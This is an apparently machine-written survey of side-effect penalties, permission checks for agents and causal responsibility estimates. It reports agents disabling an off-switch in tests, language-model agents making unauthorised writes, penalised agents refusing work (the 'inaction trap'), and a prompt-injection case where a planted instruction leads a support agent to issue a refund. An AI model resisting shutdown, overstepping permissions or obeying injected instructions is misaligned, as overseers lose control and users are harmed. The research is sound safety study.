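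For the steering robot that lacked persistent excitation, there are two unknown constants but the rank is only 1. More runs with the same steering rule don't change this, but a single run with a different rule raises the rank to 2.

Shetty and Braga-Neto make the same distinction automatically. Their program reports whether the existing data are sufficient and the agent should keep looking for a better model, another experiment of the same kind would help, or a different kind is needed. One test used a standard model of a drug taken by mouth. The concentration in the blood depends on the fraction absorbed, F, and the volume through which the drug spreads, V, only through the ratio F/V, so doubling both leaves every prediction unchanged. Taking blood samples four times as often, or for three days instead of one, left the rank at 3 out of 4. The program recommended adding an intravenous dose,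 as pharmacologists already do. F is 1 by definition for that dose, and adding it raised the rank to 4.

Constants that no permitted experiment could identify were rare in one public benchmark of equations. The initial data were enough to identify the constants in 60 of the 62 systems with unknown constants. One of the other two systems needed a run from a different starting point. The other was an electrical circuit in which three constants appeared only in two combinations, so no permitted experiment could separate them.

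The check also exposed a flaw in *DiscoverPhysics*, a benchmark in which language models try to work out the laws of simulated worlds. In two of its eleven public worlds, an explanation had to name a "fractional operator" instead of a power law to get the top grade, although the two produce identical forces in every experiment the models could run. Shetty and Braga-Neto compared each model's average results in each world. In the two flawed worlds, all 15 results with accurate predictions fell short on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle every graded claim.

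The program cannot choose and run experiments by itself. In a small demonstration, a language model had to choose between two kinds of experiment and picked the useful one in three of five attempts. Earlier sections described similar weaknesses in planning experiments. The check can also miss a set of constants that fits equally well but is far from the first, because it tests only small changes. In the drug model, swapping the rates of absorption and elimination and adjusting F gives exactly the same results for oral doses, but the matrix does not reveal this.

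A verdict that no permitted experiment can help is a proof only if the program has the model's equations and the rank does not rise at nearby values of the constants. If the program can only run the model, it tests a sample of experiments and might miss an informative one. Every verdict also depends on the model the program starts from. If the managers' model of the building has no fire door, the program might report that the robot's eastward trips identify the damage done by its trolley, when the door caused some or all of the breakages.

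## Side-effect penalties and the data they need

A robot that earns a reward only for delivering post has no reason to spare a vase. Its managers could deduct something for each broken vase, but they would also have to think of scratched walls, blocked fire exits and every other kind of damage in advance. A general side-effect penalty instead charges the agent for any unnecessary change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into a *baseline state* s′, with which the actual state s is compared, and a *deviation measure* d, which gives the distance between the two. After each step the agent receives

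r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns more than the penalty costs. It will walk around a vase, because the detour costs less than the penalty.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It requires only one observation, but it penalizes the agent for changes that others cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. With this baseline and either of the two main deviation measures described below, agents took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty they would have received if the customer had eaten it.

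The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

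*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalised only once for each action and gains nothing by reversing it. But a comparison over a single step misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by then it will break even if the agent does nothing. Researchers therefore use a model to simulate what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing, which they call an inaction rollout.

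Even with rollouts, an agent can lack a reason to prevent damage that its earlier action will cause. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider neither baseline satisfactory, because an agent should reverse some of its effects, such as an open door, and leave others alone, such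 as a rescued vase.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, note that a stepwise baseline might lead an agent driving a car to conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is least disruptive. Lindner and colleagues say that the baseline should be a safe policy. For Krakovna and colleagues, it is only what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is not penalised for outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging performance. The difference between a safe baseline and a default one matters little for a delivery robot, which can usually wait without harming anyone.

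The last two baselines need different data. For the inaction baseline, the managers need to know how the building changes without the robot. They could learn the average change by leaving the robot switched off on randomly chosen days. For the stepwise baseline, they need to know the outcome of waiting in every state where the robot acts, so overlap must hold for waiting in each of those states. They can't learn what would happen if the robot stopped halfway down the corridor by switching it off in the loading bay. For a rollout, they also need to know what would happen if the robot then kept waiting.

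### Relative reachability

An obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many states the agent has put out of reach. They define the reachability of state x from state s as

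R(s; x) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from s to x, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all policies. If x can never be reached, R is zero. *Relative reachability* is the average loss compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a robot can be in either of two places and there are two vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight states. Nobody replaces broken vases, γ is 1, and the robot could reach all eight states from the baseline. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, so d is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking both puts six out of reach, so d is 0.75. In the delivery robot's building, where the staff replace the vase, d would be zero with γ = 1, because the robot can wait until the vase is replaced.

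The formula needs the baseline state and the reachability of every state from both the baseline and the actual state. With 1,000 states, there are a million pairs of states to cover. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues treated every state as unreachable from every other until the agent had found a way between them. A robot that has always broken the vase on its way to the far wing has never seen the far wing with the vase intact, so it would not count that state as lost.

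### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They give it a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Under *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the agent receives

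R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Breaking a vase lowers the value of every goal that involves the vase. The designers do not have to guess which goals matter, because destroying an option tends to reduce the value of many goals at once. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

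The penalty covers gains as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can improve its prospects for almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In tests with a perfect model of the environment, an agent with the full AUP penalty left the switch alone, while one penalised only for losses disabled it.

AUP needs fewer comparisons than relative reachability, but its data are harder to get from an agent's ordinary work because each Qᵢ describes a policy for a goal the agent never pursues. To find the value of waiting when the goal is to arrange flowers in the vase, the robot must know what happens while it waits and how well it could arrange flowers afterwards, and a log of deliveries may contain neither.

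The version of AUP that learned without a model also failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then doing whatever best served the auxiliary goal, which could include disabling the switch a step later. If the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on, and the discount factor is 0.996 as in the experiments, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1 before scaling. Comparing disabling the switch now with waiting until someone switched the agent off would give a difference of 250. The penalty can include this difference only if the agent can predict what happens when it keeps doing nothing.

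### Where the experiments got their data

The published experiments supplied much of this information in advance or let the agents collect it by acting at random.

| Work | Outcomes of doing nothing | Reachability or values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues (2018) | A perfect model of the environment | Learned over 9,000 episodes in which random actions fell from all to none |
| Turner and colleagues (2019) | A supplied no-op (an action that does nothing); planning versions also had a perfect model | Learned over 4,000 fully random episodes and 2,000 with a fifth of actions random |
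| Krakovna and colleagues (2020) | The agent's own no-ops, assuming no change in states where it had not tried one | Learned over at least 50,000 episodes, starting with random actions |

In the last two sets of experiments, doing nothing was one of five actions, so an agent acting at random did nothing on about one step in five. This may be why Krakovna and colleagues (2020) got similar results from the agent's own no-ops and from an exact model. They rarely had to fill a gap in the data by assuming that nothing would have changed. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent never stops exploring when they prove that the penalty converges to the correct value.

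Larger environments require more exploration. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, then spent a million steps learning to pursue one auxiliary goal, and only then began to learn its task with the penalty. Across four tasks, it caused between 28 and about 75 per cent of the side effects of a similar agent without a penalty. It earned less reward than that agent on only one task.

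Wainwright and Eckersley, who built SafeLife, measure side effects by running a copy of the game forward without the agent. Because some games include random events, they compare 1,000 states from each run. Even then, two runs without an agent differed by about a tenth of the number of randomly changing cells. This method won't work for a real office building, because nobody can run a copy of it without the agent. An agent that explores at random to learn its penalty may also cause the damage the penalty is meant to prevent. Turner and colleagues note that AUP agents can still make serious mistakes during training.

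### One log, three penalties

Suppose the vase stands at the end of a conveyor belt in the east corridor. The robot passes it on every trip and never waits, and the vase survives seven trips in ten. In one possible building, the robot's trolley knocks the vase off on the other three trips, and the vase would always survive if the robot waited. In another, the belt tips it off on three trips in ten whatever the robot does. By the two-worlds argument, it is impossible to tell from the robot's log which building it is in.

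With a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 if the vase is intact at the end of the trip, passing has a value of 0.7 in both buildings. Waiting has a value of 1 in the trolley building and 0.7 in the belt building, so the correct penalty for passing, ignoring AUP's scaling, is 0.3 in the trolley building and 0 in the belt building. The value of waiting is missing from the log, so a program that learns from the log has to fill one in, and the penalty depends on the value it uses.

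| Treatment of waiting | Value of waiting | Penalty for passing | Error in the trolley building | Error in the belt building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing would have changed | 1 | 0.3 | None | 0.3 too high |
| Leave the value at zero and count only losses | 0 | 0 | 0.3 too low | None |
| Leave the value at zero and count gains and losses | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 too high | 0.7 too high |

The first row uses the assumption that Krakovna and colleagues made for untried no-ops in 2020. The third uses AUP's absolute difference without its scaling, which would divide by zero here. The second follows the penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), if the auxiliary values start at zero. The agent in that paper learned these values entirely from its own experience, which included random actions. In a simulation,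 it avoided smashing empty vats but smashed one to free a trapped person.

These differences can change what the robot does. Suppose a delivery is worth 0.2 and the penalty has a weight of 1. With a penalty of zero, the robot keeps delivering, and in the trolley building it keeps breaking three vases in every ten trips. With a penalty of 0.3 or 0.7, it stops delivering. In the belt building, the post then stays in the loading bay and as many vases break as before.

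Tong and colleagues' method also handles random outcomes poorly, because it stores the best result seen so far instead of an average. Once the vase had survived one trip, the value of passing would be 1, and the penalty would stay at zero even if the robot later learned that waiting was perfectly safe. Their simulated world did not have this problem because smashing a vat always had the same result.

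The managers could get the missing data by making the robot wait beside the vase on randomly chosen occasions, though inspecting the belt might be quicker. About 384 waits would estimate the vase's survival rate to within 5 percentage points.

Even then, the robot would know only averages. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. An agent in the room should not interfere when the person is about to knock over the vase, and should not break it itself at other times. The right baseline therefore depends on what was about to happen that particular time. A simulator can repeat a run with the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues find it unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues favour an earlier suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline.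 The calculation for the two buildings made this comparison, which suits a penalty that the robot has to work out before it acts.

### When a penalty stops the agent from learning

A penalty changes what an agent does, and therefore what it records. Suppose a robot in the belt building passes the vase once, waits once, and from then on does whichever has the higher reward after the penalty. With probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the vase breaks when it passes and survives when it waits. The robot then estimates the penalty at 1, although the true penalty is zero, and so it waits. As it keeps waiting, it learns that only 70 per cent of vases survive, and the estimated penalty falls towards 0.7. But a delivery is worth only 0.2, so the robot almost certainly never passes the vase again, and its estimate for passing remains based on the one trip when the vase broke.

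A robot that waits does correct its errors about waiting. If it had a good estimate for passing but wrongly assumed that the vase is always safe when it waits, it would stop, see vases break anyway, and resume its deliveries. The opposite error lasts longer, because a robot in the trolley building with a penalty of zero has no reason to wait and so never gets the evidence that would raise the penalty.

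This argument is an inference from how the penalties work, and the experiments support only parts of it. Turner and colleagues (2020) found that an AUP agent stopped moving when they made λ large enough. Lindner and colleagues expect the same wherever small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. They warn that as designers lower λ step by step, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to being unsafe.

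Penalties on language models can have a similar effect. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty but no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends keeping the outcome reward and adding credit for fulfilling the requirement. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that lose reward for errors but may decline to answer. In one simulation, the best policy would have answered 46.9 per cent of questions, but the penalised model gained none of the benefit of answering them. If a model trained with GRPO always declines, its scores provide no training signal to make it start answering again.

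### Listing what an agent may change

Managers can avoid estimating a baseline by specifying which changes they permit. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which a system asks a human overseer which features of its environment it may alter. The delivery robot might have permission to open doors, call lifts and move post. Checking its behaviour against this list requires a record of what it did, but not an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

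The method works best when an action and its effect are the same thing, as when a software agent edits a calendar. A rule against touching the vase is also easy to check if the robot has a contact sensor. A rule that no vase may break is harder to check, because the managers would again have to find out whether the robot or the belt broke it. Someone also has to write the list, and a list of permitted actions can miss indirect damage, such as damage caused by a draught from a door the robot was allowed to open.

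*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this approach to language-model agents in a benchmark called SABench. It contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark specifies the goal and the changes, or writes, that the user has authorised. A program then finds the unauthorised writes,

U = W \ (A ∪ B),

where W is the set of writes the agent made, A is the set the user authorised, B is a small set of bookkeeping writes such as marking an answered message as read, and the backslash means "except those in". In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault. The support system has an open ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply and also added a comment to the ticket, which the user had not requested.

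Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in all. The agents met the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made unauthorised writes in 15.2 per cent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised write, so a test that checked only task success would have missed these writes.

The 12.8 per cent figure depends heavily on 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any write counts as a breach. These tasks have no goal condition, so the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. They account for 192 of the 252 successful runs that included a breach. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised write.

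Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. GPT-5.4 met 88.1 per cent of goals and made unauthorised writes in 7.5 per cent of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 met 87.6 per cent and made them in 23.9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. Unauthorised writes were about twice as common when the relevant records were linked to one another or spread across several tools.

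People do not always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. If only writes visible outside the organisation count as breaches, the overall breach rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent.

Permission rules can also discourage useful action. Instructing three models to ask before any external write or any write to something the user had not named reduced unauthorised writes by 52 to 71 per cent, but it also reduced the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes in the main test, at 5.5 per cent, but it also asked unnecessary questions most often, on 17.3 per cent of the unambiguous tasks.

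SABench measures breaches of permission, not harm. It counts the extra comment on the support ticket as a breach even if the comment saves a colleague an hour, but does not count an authorised reply that gives the client dangerous advice. To tell whether either message caused counterfactual harm, meaning that it left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, an investigator would need to know what would have happened without it.

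## What responsibility estimates require beyond exploration

Suppose the robot's managers chose its corridor by coin toss on thousands of trips. The vase broke on 30 per cent of eastward trips and 20 per cent of westward ones, so going east raises the risk by 10 percentage points. This morning the toss came up east and the vase broke. The managers want to know whether it would have survived a westward trip but, as the first section explained, they cannot find out by tossing the coin more times.

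An action passes the *but-for test*, a standard test of causation in law, if the outcome would not have happened without it. The managers cannot apply the test directly, but they can ask how likely the robot's choice is to pass it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the *probability of necessity*:

PN = P(the vase would have survived a westward trip | the robot went east and the vase broke).

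### What a perfect experiment leaves open

On 100 typical mornings, the vase would break on 30 if the robot went east and on 20 if it went west. The experiment identifies both totals, but not the number of mornings on which the vase would break whichever way the robot went. If there are 20 such mornings, going west would have saved the vase on only 10 of the 30, so PN is 1/3. If there are none, going west would have saved it on all 30, and PN is 1.

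In general, if harm follows with probability p₁ after the action and p₀ without it, and the action was assigned at random,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range without further data or assumptions. The range remains even after an agent tries every action at random, although doing so shrinks the worst-case bounds on average effects to a single value.

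The lower limit exceeds one half whenever the action more than doubles the risk. Courts have often required a doubled risk before holding someone liable under the "more probable than not" standard. Tian and Pearl consider this rule conservative, because PN can exceed one half even when the risk has not doubled. Going east multiplies the robot's risk by 1.5, so PN could be above or below one half.

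Measuring more about each morning can help even when making more trips would not. Suppose the managers also record the wind. On the windiest fifth of mornings, the vase always breaks, whichever way the robot goes. On the other mornings, it never breaks when the robot goes west, but breaks on one in eight eastward trips. The overall breakage rates are still 30 per cent for eastward trips and 20 per cent for westward trips, but PN is now 0 if this morning was windy and 1 if it was calm.

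Responsibility is harder to estimate for a repair bill than for a yes-or-no breakage. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) finds that for outcomes like the bill, the probability of causation generally can't be narrowed to a single value, only to a range. Even a weak assumption can shrink that range substantially, such as the assumption that mornings with a high bill on one route tend to have a high bill on the other.

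### Assuming that the action never prevents harm

Analysts often assume *no prevention*, also called monotonicity, which here means that going east never saves a vase that would have broken on a westward trip. All 20 mornings are then among the 30, and PN is exactly (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3 = 1/3, the bottom of the range, so the assumption favours the robot. It would be false in the building where the draught from the western door topples the vase.

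Data can sometimes refute the assumption. Suppose the managers also let the robot choose its own route for a while. If going east never saves a vase, no way of choosing routes breaks fewer vases than always going west. A breakage rate of 15 per cent would therefore disprove the assumption, provided that conditions in the building had not changed. A rate between 20 and 30 per cent would be compatible with the assumption but not prove it.

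Records of unforced choices can also narrow the range, because a choice may be a clue to what would have happened under a different one. Tian and Pearl use invented figures to illustrate this with a lawsuit over a drug that may have killed a patient, Mr A.

| Source | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

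For someone who took the drug in the trial and died, the trial data put PN between 0.125 and 1. Mr A chose the drug himself, so the trial data alone do not narrow his PN. Combining them with data on patients who chose for themselves gives an exact value. Suppose 1,000 patients choose the drug and 1,000 refuse it. Based on the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 would die if nobody took it. But 28 of the patients who refuse it die, so none of those who choose it would have died without it, and Mr A's PN is 1.

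Terminally ill patients avoided the drug, so a simple comparison of 2 deaths with 28 makes it look protective. The same confounding makes the combined data so informative. A robot that always goes east when left to itself provides no such clue, and its range stays at 1/3 to 1. If its own choices vary, the managers can collect both kinds of data at once by logging its intended routes, as described earlier.

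### If chance is real

The calculation with 100 mornings assumed that each morning has a definite outcome for both routes. Watson and Beckers (2026) study outcomes that stay random even when every cause is fixed, in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. If breakages are like this and have no hidden causes, the result of the eastward trip gives no information about what would have happened on a westward one. PN is then the survival rate for westward trips, 0.8.

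The range without assumptions is the same for both kinds of model. For random outcomes, the weaker version of the no-prevention assumption is that going east never lowers the *probability* of a breakage, and 1/3 is then only a lower limit. The managers therefore need a view on whether the building's randomness is real or only reflects what they have not measured, but both views fit the same experimental results. Watson and Beckers mention that the statistician Dawid has questioned whether many causal problems need such unobservable quantities.

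### When no single action was necessary

The but-for test can give odd answers even to someone who knows everything. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so nobody's vote passes. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead count how many other things would have to change before the result depended on a particular voter. If the smallest such number is N, the voter's *degree of responsibility* is

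1 / (N + 1).

In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one voter could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1, and the five on the losing side have zero. The majority's degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

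The calculation assumes that the facts and the mechanism are known. For an election, these are the ballots and the majority rule. Other cases need more detail. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If a model includes only the throws and the broken bottle, the two children are interchangeable and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes which rock hit, Suzy still has 1/2 but Billy has zero. Even a log of every combination of throws would be inadequate if it didn't record which rock hit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that Suzy's degree depends on which alternative situations the modeller allows.

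Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. To estimate blame, an investigator also needs a record of what information the agent had before it acted.

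### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off an action left someone. They define the harm as

h = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) | what happened ],

where U(actual) is how well off the person is, and U(default) is how well off they would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. Cases in which the action helped count as zero harm and contribute to a separate measure of benefit.

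Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent recovery rate. The first harms nobody, but half of the people killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

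Benefit minus harm always equals the average effect, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second). A trial that records only recoveries identifies this difference, but the harm could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 with either treatment.

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λh from an agent's objective, where h is harm and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids it. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some environment. The proof again compares worlds with the same observable statistics. Such an objective ranks the actions the same way in each world, even though the more harmful action differs between worlds.

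The main example is aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective disorder. Earlier researchers had combined randomised trials to fit a curve of symptom improvement against dose. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 milligrams a day. With a heavy penalty (λ = 100) for harm relative to taking no drug, the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams. A dose that gives 2 per cent less improvement can cause 90 per cent less harm.

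The trials support the estimates of average improvement at each dose, and therefore the figure of 19.3 milligrams. They cannot show how a patient who took that dose would have done without it. To estimate that, the causal model assumes that the curve's coefficients vary at random and that any remaining noise in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at every dose, so the noise cancels out when harm is calculated. If the noise were independent at each dose, the same trial results would imply more harm from any dose above zero.

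When nobody has a credible causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm instead. This is cautious but can hide real differences. In their example, it would assign a harm of 0.2 to both treatments, including the one that harms nobody.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related penalty to decisions made over time. Exchangeability is not enough to identify the *harm rate*, the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than the alternative, so they assume a correlation ρ between each person's two potential outcomes. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 and, under either action, outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. By their formula, the harm rate is 36 per cent if ρ is zero and 13 per cent if ρ is 0.9. The data cannot identify ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend repeating the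 analysis with a range of plausible values.

### Outcomes with several causes

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its figures, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the probability of necessity (PN) is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51 = 85 per cent for smoking and (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51 = 79 per cent for asbestos. These sum to 164 per cent because many of the cancers needed both exposures.

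Luo and colleagues give an exposure all the responsibility for a cancer if it acted alone. They divide the responsibility equally between the two exposures if the cancer needed both or if either would have been enough. Smoking's share is then 51.8 per cent, asbestos's is 45.6 per cent, and the remaining 2.7 per cent goes to the worker's background risk. The four rates do not identify how many cancers are of each type, but the shares under this rule do not depend on those numbers. If the rule instead gave neither exposure any responsibility when either would have been enough, smoking's share could be anywhere from 45.7 to 51.8 per cent.

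The same data requirement applies to agents that act together. If two robots share a building and each has two possible routes, their managers need outcomes for all four combinations, so randomising one robot's route while the other always goes east is not enough. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. Estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for each combination to within 5 percentage points could take about 393,000 runs.

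### Agents acting in sequence

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies several agents that act step by step, each seeing only part of the situation. Such a decision process specifies how likely each next state is after each combination of actions, but not which state would have followed in a particular run if one agent had acted differently.

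Triantafyllou and colleagues supply the missing mechanism by rewriting each random step as a fixed function of the previous state, the actions and some random numbers. They can then change one action, keep the random numbers that produced the original run, and calculate what would have followed. Many functions reproduce the same probabilities but give different outcomes for the changed action. In their experiments they use one called Gumbel-max, which rules out certain implausible outcomes. They also assume that the investigator knows both the functions and the random numbers.

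Choosing Gumbel-max affects the estimate. For an outcome with only two values, it always gives the lower end of Tian and Pearl's range, which is 1/3 for the broken vase. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that ranges covering every compatible model are often very wide, sometimes from 0 to 1, and that the uncertainty compounds over several steps.

In a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) make a different assumption. They simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. For one run in which the treatment failed, they estimated that it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46 per cent of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards,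 and the rest came through the patient's condition. These figures rely on the assumption, called noise monotonicity, which restricts only what would have happened and nothing observable, so even unlimited records of ordinary treatment could not refute it.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) avoid the need for such a condition by measuring how much each agent's strategy raised the probability of the outcome. In their example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. The probability of a crash would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked and 0.6 if only the second had, because the second's brakes are less reliable on snow. If both had braked, it would have been 0.12.

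The first vehicle's failure to brake therefore adds 0.48 or 0.8 to the risk, depending on whether the second brakes. The second vehicle's failure adds 0.08 or 0.4, depending on whether the first brakes. Mu and Najib measure each vehicle's responsibility by averaging its two figures, which gives its Shapley value. The first vehicle's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, which add up to the 0.88 that the vehicles could have avoided.

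This account assumes that the probability of every transition is known, along with the strategies the agents used and those they could have used instead. Engineers could estimate the crash probabilities by randomising both vehicles' braking on a test track. But every crash that follows the same strategies gets the same split of responsibility, including one in which the second vehicle would have slid into the junction whatever it did.

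### Disputes over the definition

Researchers and courts disagree about which of these quantities should define responsibility. In a case described by Luo and colleagues, exposure to asbestos at work had multiplied a claimant's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, by about 1.18. That guarantees only that the PN was at least about 0.15. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work because it had "materially increased the risk".

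Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) give another example in which tests of causation disagree. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The bodyguard's choice fails the but-for test, but it counts as a cause under an influential definition by Halpern and Pearl, which allows an investigator to hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counter-intuitive because neither choice would have saved the victim.

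One proposed definition of responsibility takes account of the information behind each action. In simulated card games, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. To apply this definition to the poisoning, an investigator must know how the assassin would have responded to an antidote in the wine. If the bodyguard always chooses the water, the log contains no evidence of that response.

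Researchers also disagree about how to define harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that the definition used by Richens and colleagues relies on the but-for test and on a default action that someone has to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the rival definition implies harm where there is none and is impractical to compute for most machine-learning models.

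The choice of definition determines what data an investigator needs.

| Measure | What randomised experiments can supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and Najib's split | Outcome rates for every combination of strategies | A list of the strategies each agent could have used |
| Probability of necessity | Outcome rates with and without the action | How the two outcomes go together in a single case; otherwise only a range |
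| Luo and colleagues' shares | Outcome rates for all four combinations of causes | The assumption that neither cause prevents the outcome |
| Counterfactual harm | The spread of outcomes under the action and the default | How the two outcomes go together, a default action and a value for each outcome |
| Degree of responsibility | Evidence about how the mechanism works | The full mechanism and the facts of the case, including intermediate events |

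The robot's managers cannot repeat this morning to see how the two outcomes are related, but developers of software agents can sometimes approximate this by replaying a saved run.

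## Tests of responsibility estimates in language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. If the run fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. They can look for the faulty step in the run's transcript, or have another model (a *judge*) look for it. They can also use replay, which means restoring an earlier point, changing a step and seeing whether the run still fails.

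*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but the mistake is its decision one step earlier.

### What transcript judges can do

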